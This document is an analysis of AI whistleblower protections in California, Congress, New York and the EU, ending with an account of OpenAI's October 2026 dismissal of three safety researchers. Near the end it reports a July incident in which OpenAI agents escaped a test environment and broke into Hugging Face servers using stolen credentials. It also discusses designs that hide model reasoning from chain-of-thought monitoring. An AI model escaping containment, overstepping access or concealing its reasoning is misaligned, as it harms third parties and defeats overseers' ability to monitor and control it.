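Lawrence Lessig, who advised the Right to Warn group, has criticised the law's requirement that employees have reasonable cause for their belief. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, he argued that a good-faith standard, which now applies only to anonymous internal reports, would be simpler for employees. The difference matters most for someone with a sincere but general fear. An employee who thinks every sufficiently capable model will escape control has a good-faith belief, but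 she may find it hard to show reasonable cause, or a "specific" danger from the model her company has just released.

The main argument for the stricter standard is that outside reports can start government inquiries, so the state has some interest in filtering out baseless reports. Luskin calls the requirement a departure from standard whistleblower law, but section 1102.5 also requires reasonable cause. The mixture of standards is harder to defend. LawAI points out that an employee who properly uses the internal channel in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires her. The act does not forbid companies to try to identify her, and if only covered employees can use the channel, the company will have fewer people to suspect.

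SB 53 is less clear than it should be about what an employee can win. Luskin notes that the act does not list back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically do, and that it allows arbitration agreements, which move disputes from open court to a private hearing. LawAI and Greenberg Traurig think employees can seek damages, and the act preserves remedies under other state laws. Still, a plain list of remedies would help employees decide whether to risk their careers.

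The state's penalties for retaliation are also small. The Labor Code's existing maximum is $10,000, which is 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large frontier developer. The act's own fine of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or breaches its own framework, but not when it retaliates against an employee.

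An employee might accept these risks if she expected the government to act on her report, but LawAI doubts that it could. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General can pass a report on to the governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General publish the report.

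Ganz and Koch report that in a survey of frontier lab employees by AIWI, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded, so this result means little by itself. They also object that SB 53 leaves the main burden on employees, because a company that discovers a new danger in a model it has already released does not have to report the danger until it causes harm. There are limited exceptions. For example, a company must report a model that deceives it in the way the act describes, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

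LawAI and Luskin both criticise the lack of explicit confidentiality for people who report to the government, but this criticism is only partly right. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Attorney General's office must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The assessor in the first test case should therefore probably have called the hotline before writing a letter.

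### The law in 2026

Much of the early work for companies was administrative. A January 2026 article for corporate lawyers on Mondaq advised companies to identify their covered employees, send the required notices and check that their non-disclosure agreements allowed protected reports. The notices could also help employees, since one addressed to covered employees is useful evidence if the company later claims that the recipient was never covered.

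Ganz and Koch wrote that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which they thought might be the act's most important effect. When the Mondaq article appeared, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official incident reporting system and was taking reports through contact details on its website.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report annually, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the disclosures from covered employees that his office has reviewed. These reports should give the first official indication of how much employees use the new right. They will be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that employees are afraid, or that few people know they are covered. Because the reports need to include only covered employees' disclosures, they might omit a letter from an engineer who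 reports a broken framework under section 1102.5.

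## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect more people and more kinds of reports than California's SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It had not become law by December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

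### Who and what the bill would protect

The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines a "covered individual" as any current or former employee or independent contractor. The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would bind almost any employer, from OpenAI to a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

The bill would protect contractors whom an AI company hires directly to attack its model. It would give less protection to an expert employed by an outside testing firm. The firm could not fire her for reporting what she found, but the AI company could stop giving the firm work, because the bill protects individuals rather than firms.

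One of the two kinds of report the bill covers concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise, even if nobody has yet done so. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on how easily foreign actors could steal OpenAI's models would probably fit this definition. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising those concerns. But he shared the memo with board members, and the only recipients the bill names for internal reports are supervisors and others "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem. A court might have to decide whether that includes an outside director.

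An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would protect reports about conduct that breaks no law. In the hypothetical case of the model that could help an amateur make a virus, both the assessor and the engineer outside the safety team could report the danger.

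The wording is weak because it covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If an employee told her manager about a danger on the day she found it and he fired her that afternoon, the company could argue that she had reported no violation because nobody had yet failed to respond. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting covered employees report the danger, and Congress could do the same with a small amendment. The engineer who discovered a skipped safety test in 2024 would have the opposite problem, because she knew that managers had failed to do something but might struggle to identify a specific danger without test results.

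Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove lawbreaking. The bill's text is somewhat stricter, because it protects information about conduct that the whistleblower "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation.

The bill would protect employees who report outside the company to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, but not those who report to journalists. It would also protect only "lawful" acts, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company might therefore argue that an employee who disclosed trade secrets to report a legal but dangerous product did not act lawfully.

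### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from the federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers, and those burdens are similar to California's. The aviation law also lets the Department of Labor order an employer to reinstate a worker while the case continues.

An employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days and the delay was not due to her bad faith. The bill allows up to six years for such lawsuits, or three from when she learned the relevant facts. But she must first complain to the department, and the aviation procedure normally allows 90 days for that, so an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could lose her claim.

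An employee who won would get her job back with the seniority she would otherwise have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Doubling the back pay matters most when a case takes years and less if she finds a new job quickly, because back pay generally covers only the earnings she lost.

Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not force them into arbitration first. The bill also covers retaliation after employment ends. Under it, a former OpenAI employee would have had a strong claim if the company had cancelled his vested equity because he wrote to a senator, but not if it had done so because he criticised the company in a newspaper.

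A dispute at OpenAI shows how the burden of proof might matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. She would probably not have been helped by SB 53's protection for reports of danger, which covers only catastrophic risks. Under the federal bill, she could have argued that she had warned her superiors about a failure to respond to a danger to children. If she had then shown that her warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her anyway. A well-documented discrimination complaint from before she spoke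 up could have met that burden.

### Which of SB 53's gaps it would close

| | Federal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers? | Almost any | Frontier developers |
| Who may report a danger? | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| What danger? | A failure to respond to any substantial and specific danger | A danger from a catastrophic risk |
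| What misconduct? | Security lapses and AI-related breaches of federal law | Breaches of the act's transparency rules |
| Which outside recipients? | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | California's Attorney General or a federal authority |
| What must she believe? | A reasonable belief | Reasonable cause; good faith for anonymous internal reports |
| What must the employer prove? | An independent reason, by clear and convincing evidence | The same |
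| Where does she start? | The Labor Department | A court |
| What can she win? | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | An injunction and legal fees; the act does not list damages |
| Can a contract require arbitration? | No | The act does not forbid it |
| Must the company run an anonymous channel? | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |

The bill would close most of the gaps in SB 53 that critics have identified. It has no casualty threshold, so it would cover reports of a danger to 49 people, a series of separate deaths, or a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help. It would also make clear that employees are protected when they write to a member of Congress.

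The bill would not protect an employee who goes to the press after regulators have ignored her. Unlike SB 53, it would not require companies to tell staff about their rights or update them on an investigation. It would also give regulators no new power to act on reports of conduct that is legal. An employee in California would still have reason to use SB 53, and she could do so because the federal bill contains no clause overriding state law.

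The bill's breadth is also companies' best argument against it. Trade groups had already called SB 53's similar standard subjective, and that act applies it only to safety staff and catastrophic risks. Under the federal bill, any employee who disagreed with how a company handled a risk could claim that the response was not "appropriate", a word the bill does not define. The reasonable-belief requirement would filter out some weak claims, but employers would still have to pay to defend against them. Defining an appropriate response, perhaps by reference to the company's own published safety rules, would help both sides.

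### Supporters and the attempt to pass it

Grassley's original co-sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. By May 2026, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, also listed Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, as a co-sponsor. According to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House that went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

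Supporters gave different reasons for backing the bill. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* focused on restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, which it said discouraged current and former staff from approaching the federal government. In a release from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called transparency in AI "a public interest and national security imperative".

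The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy also endorsed the bill, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That article argues from ordinary consumer harm, citing chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and can contribute to mental health crises. Such harm would seldom meet SB 53's threshold.

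The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. BillTrack50 recorded no action on the bill in the year after its introduction.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. The attempt failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected, if anyone did, or why. The failure is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote, because a single senator can block such a request and may do so over procedure or an unrelated dispute.

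Even if the Senate had agreed, the bill could not have become law that month. The House had already left Washington until after the November midterm elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported on 18 September in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. The bill was separate from the broader AI measures then before the House. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several of these, including one that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

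The midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless Congress passes the whistleblower bill in the last weeks of its session, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, but the bill has had Democratic sponsors from the start, so it does not depend on a Republican majority.

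### Other federal bills and California's law

Congress could also protect AI whistleblowers as part of a broader safety law. But such a law might pre-empt, or override, the state protections for employees in California.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), section 113 would have forbidden developers of frontier models to retaliate against whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would also have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

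The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It is unclear whether section 113 survived. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the Act's main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to independent review, but does not list a ban on retaliation. An unsigned summary by PolicyRisk mentions a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to the government, but confidentiality alone does not stop an employer from firing someone it identifies as the source.

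The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still help whistleblowers indirectly by giving them more violations to report. Unlike SB 53, it counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is killed or injured. If a developer hid such an incident when it had to report it, an employee could report a breach of federal law, and both Grassley's bill and California's general whistleblower statute would protect the employee for doing so.

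Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower sections is debatable, because they regulate how a company treats its employees, not how it builds a model. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text, since an employee cannot wait for a court to decide it before she reports. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan was reworking the bill in November to override only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

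Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, is clearer on this point. It would require frontier developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on Politico's report. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. In a statement reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft would leave states free to pass whistleblower laws.

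One critic quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* said that the draft would replace almost all of SB 53. California's ban on retaliation could still survive, even if the state lost the transparency duties that employees can report companies for breaching. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, warned that states could no longer require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

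An engineer outside the safety team is protected when reporting that a company violated its safety framework only because SB 53 makes the violation illegal. If federal law removed the duty to follow the framework, he would need an equivalent federal duty. Anthropic's draft would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, so whether he kept his protection would depend on how demanding the federal rules were. In June, the company said Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

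### One federal rule or a federal minimum

Even people who want states to regulate AI in other ways have good reason to support federal whistleblower protection. An engineer in Texas may know as much about a dangerous model as a colleague in San Francisco, and her protection should not depend on which office she works in. Some dangers, such as foreign governments stealing models, are mainly matters for federal agencies. A single set of rules would also be simpler for companies with staff in several states and easier for employees to learn.

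But none of this requires Congress to abolish state protections. A company that doesn't retaliate complies with every state's ban on retaliation, whereas two states' audit requirements might conflict. Different state rules on notices and internal channels create some extra work, but not much for companies of this size.

A single federal rule would also make employees depend on the Labor Department, which answers to the president. An administration friendly to an AI company might handle complaints against the company slowly. Grassley's bill limits this risk by allowing a lawsuit after 180 days, but that is a long time for someone who has lost her income. Under SB 53, a covered employee can go straight to a state court and ask for an early injunction. If Congress passed Grassley's bill as written, she would keep that option and could also seek double back pay under federal law.

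## Reporting to New York and to the European Union

Two government offices outside California have asked AI staff to report to them. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the European AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened a channel for insiders in November 2025. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, made a similar appeal in September 2026. In both places, protection against retaliation comes from a general whistleblower law that predates these requests, and neither law offers much protection to an employee in San Francisco.

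### New York's portal and Labor Law 740

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General James urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to tell the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can report through her office's secure whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

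A law-firm article on Mondaq lists the laws James could use. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over hacking. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. All of these laws punish violations, so a tip that a lawful product is dangerous might be useful to her but would not by itself give her a case.

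The law does more for the employee who sends the tip. Labor Law section 740, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from retaliating against an employee for telling a supervisor or a public body about a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Public bodies include courts, legislators and government agencies at every level. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors, applies to employers of any size, and does not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Before a 2022 amendment, according to an article on JD Supra, the law protected only reports of actual violations that involved such a danger to the public or healthcare fraud.

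If the assessor who got past the virus filter worked in New York, section 740 would protect her letter to James. The statute would also protect the engineer outside the safety team, whom SB 53 probably leaves out. The engineer who discovered a skipped test would have a harder case. She doesn't know what the test would have shown, so a court might not call the danger "specific".

Section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before going to a public body. This is a serious drawback because it undermines the anonymity the portal promises. A manager who hears a complaint from an employee and later hears from the Attorney General about the same problem will have a good idea who reported it.

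Three of the five exceptions matter most to AI staff: when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, when the employee reasonably believes her supervisor would conceal or destroy evidence, and when she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will not act. The last would often apply to a skipped test, because the managers who skipped it already know. But the employee has to judge whether the exception applies before she reports, and a court may disagree with her years later.

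An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can win reinstatement or pay in place of it, lost wages, legal costs, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The civil penalty is at most $10,000, so punitive damages are the greater deterrent. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds and, unlike California law, the section does not require clear and convincing evidence of those grounds. A court can order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

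### Why the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section

The RAISE Act originally included whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that legislators removed them in 2025, along with a requirement for outside audits, before passing the bill. Assembly member Alex Bores, the sponsor, said his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists whistleblower protection as one of the main differences between the two laws.

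Bores was largely right about which reports the law protects. Section 740 covers more people and more dangers than SB 53. But a dedicated section could have dropped the requirement to tell the employer first, at least for catastrophic risks, and required companies to run an anonymous internal channel. It could also have banned contracts that prevent employees from reporting, which section 740 does not expressly do.

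The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will still help employees, as SB 53 does, by giving them more violations to report. It imposes largely the same duties on developers as SB 53, but gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Section 740 will protect employees who report a breach of these duties. They may have violations to report even before 2027, because section 740 defines "law" to include any state's statutes, and on its plain wording that includes SB 53.

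Under New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The office must review the reports that developers send, but it is not required to review the public's. An employee with a serious concern would therefore do better to use the Attorney General's portal, or to write to both offices.

Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to SB 53's, with independent safety audits added. The state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of danger, whatever SB 315 adds for whistleblowers. The audits could catch problems that no employee reports, but if a company showed its auditor incomplete results, its staff might be the only people who knew.

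### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. To be protected, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported the information, that it was true and fell within the directive's scope.

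The directive provides for three kinds of reporting:

- **Internal.** Companies with 50 or more workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that.
- **External.** A whistleblower may go to a public authority after reporting internally, or straight away. The authority normally has the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases.
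- **Public.** She may go to the press if she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.

She can also skip the first two stages if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can do the same if she has reasonable grounds to believe that going to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

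This is close to what the Right to Warn letter asked for in its fourth principle, but the directive also gives courts a role. If a company or an authority replies on time that it has looked into the matter and disagrees, a court can decide whether that was appropriate action. The whistleblower still takes a risk, since the court will decide only after she has published.

The EU directive's burden of proof also favours the employee more than California's does. She must show only that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm at work, not that the report contributed to her dismissal. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds. A non-disclosure agreement cannot take these rights away, and she is not liable for breaking one if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach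 of law.

The directive's main weakness is its material scope. It protects reports of conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules, but not reports of danger as such. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of that act, so protection for AI staff depends heavily on what the act requires. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but does not appear to have moved the date for whistleblowers. Staff who work on high-risk systems will have less to report until those duties apply, because failing to meet them is not yet a breach.

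The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Companies whose models pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. Suppose the engineer who discovered the skipped test worked in her company's Dublin office, and the company had released the model in Europe. Skipping a test of whether the model can help someone build biological weapons could well breach those duties, so she could report it with the directive's protection. She would be in a better position than in New York, where she might have to show a specific danger. A colleague in London would have to rely on British law, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

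### The AI Office's tool and the San Francisco employee

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a model provider send reports and documents anonymously, in any official EU language. They can then answer questions and follow progress through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. A hurried employee could mistake the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* for this one. The complaints tool is open to anyone, but it requires a name and contact details.

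According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office has committed to the directive's deadlines. AIWI calls the confidentiality rules strong as written but could not verify them in practice. AIWI is not entirely independent, because it advised the office on drafting those rules.

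An engineer at an American company in San Francisco can use the tool, but the EU won't protect her from retaliation if her employer finds out. AIWI explains that the directive's protection covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law.

American law mostly does not fill this gap. SB 53 protects covered employees who write to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code concerns breaches of American law. If the same conduct also broke SB 53, she could try to argue that the AI Office counts as a government agency, but that argument is too weak to risk her career on. The federal trade secrets immunity covers confidential disclosures to American officials and to lawyers, so sending trade secrets to the AI Office could expose her to a lawsuit. AIWI points out that she might have protection through the SEC if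 the company had materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

Her main protection would therefore be anonymity. AIWI thinks people might use the tool anyway for its confidentiality and the office's expertise, and notes that the SEC gave 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021 to people outside the United States. But the SEC offers money to offset the risk, and the AI Office does not. An engineer who wants legal protection should see a lawyer and consider the California channel first. Anyone can also send James a tip, but section 740 is a New York employment law that probably would not cover someone who works in California, and SB 53 does not list another state's attorney general as a recipient.

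### Whether the offices can act on a report

The New York and EU offices have quite different powers. A common objection to reporting to either is that an employee risks her career to inform an office with too few people or too little power to act.

| | New York Attorney General | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Which reports does the local law protect? | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
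| Must she tell her employer first? | Usually | No |
| What can the office act on? | Violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act; serious systemic risks |
| What is the largest fine under the AI law? | From 2027, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can it take a model off the market? | It would need a court order | Yes |
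| May she go to the press if the office does nothing? | No protection | Yes, on the directive's conditions |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the company to reduce a serious systemic risk.

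The objection was strongest in New York when James issued her alert, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force and she had no specialist team. On 17 November she announced an AI enforcement unit. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team focused solely on AI, but that the office was still hiring lawyers for it. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give other investigators technical help.

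Large developers will pay for the separate office that administers the RAISE Act, so its budget should depend less on the legislature. The Paypers also reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. If both hire well, their staff should be able to understand a technical report from an insider.

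State officials themselves think their powers are not enough. Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which James and more than 20 other attorneys general told Congress that federal oversight was "urgently needed", despite their efforts to hold AI companies to existing state laws. But James could still act under existing law if, for example, an AI company's employee reported that the company's AI agents had broken into another firm's computers.

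The EU's enforcement powers are considerable, but AIWI cautions that the AI Office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules. Few people receive the reports, but this is weak evidence of a staffing problem because limiting access also protects whistleblowers' identities. The directive also partly addresses the concern about enforcement by allowing whistleblowers to go public if an authority doesn't take appropriate action in time. In New York, an employee whose report goes unread has no protected next step except writing to another public body.

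Reporting to an office may be worthwhile even if it cannot act immediately. A dated report makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned of the danger, and several reports about the same model may persuade an investigator when one would not. These benefits go mostly to the public, while the employee bears the risk. They are therefore a better reason to keep the channels open than for an employee to use them without good legal protection.

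Neither office appears to have published how many reports it has received from AI staff. New York's RAISE Act office must issue annual reports from January 2028, but they will give the number of critical safety incidents it has reviewed and need not include tips sent to the Attorney General's portal.

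## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything, and think OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. On the facts known so far, California's SB 53 did not protect what they told people outside OpenAI, but it may have protected their warnings to its executives.

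### Their work at OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the notes a reasoning model writes while working through a problem. Wang was a co-author. Researchers can read these notes for signs of misbehaviour, and the co-authors wanted AI companies to preserve that ability. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the subject became contentious in the summer of 2026.

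Some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

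In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. According to the Associated Press (2026), they used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI let METR and Redwood in for six days to investigate. Korbak was the main technical contact. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was therefore both a campaigner on model architectures and part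 of an inquiry that OpenAI had approved, so a message to him could have concerned either role.

Wang was best known for "pacing", her word for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so safety work can catch up. She signed the July open letter on pacing by staff at several AI companies. In a post that Zvi quotes, she counted 1,386 signatories and guessed they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies.

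### The leak inquiry and what followed

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI's security team questioned Wang, Korbak and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, the company called the three researchers to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

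The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that day, initially without naming the researchers. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

The researchers then wrote to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep supporting open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules for working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader answered the letter in a memo to staff on 7 October. The researchers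 published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. The Journal published its account of the phone checks and disappearing messages later that month.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it did not. However, the assessors have limited freedom to report what staff tell them. Apollo Research, another of the four, said in a statement reprinted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

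There is a case for that rule, since one employee may be mistaken, but it would work badly if employees stopped talking to assessors. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as saying she was worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

### The researchers' account

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He told the Journal that the company had also complained about his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned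 channels". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni says that in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him challenging the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. "I expect they will not, because our firing was pretextual," he wrote. After the Journal's investigation came out, he was less certain of the motive and said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

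Both men say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason. She says it told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work. She says that she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and that it never did. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody else what was in the email.

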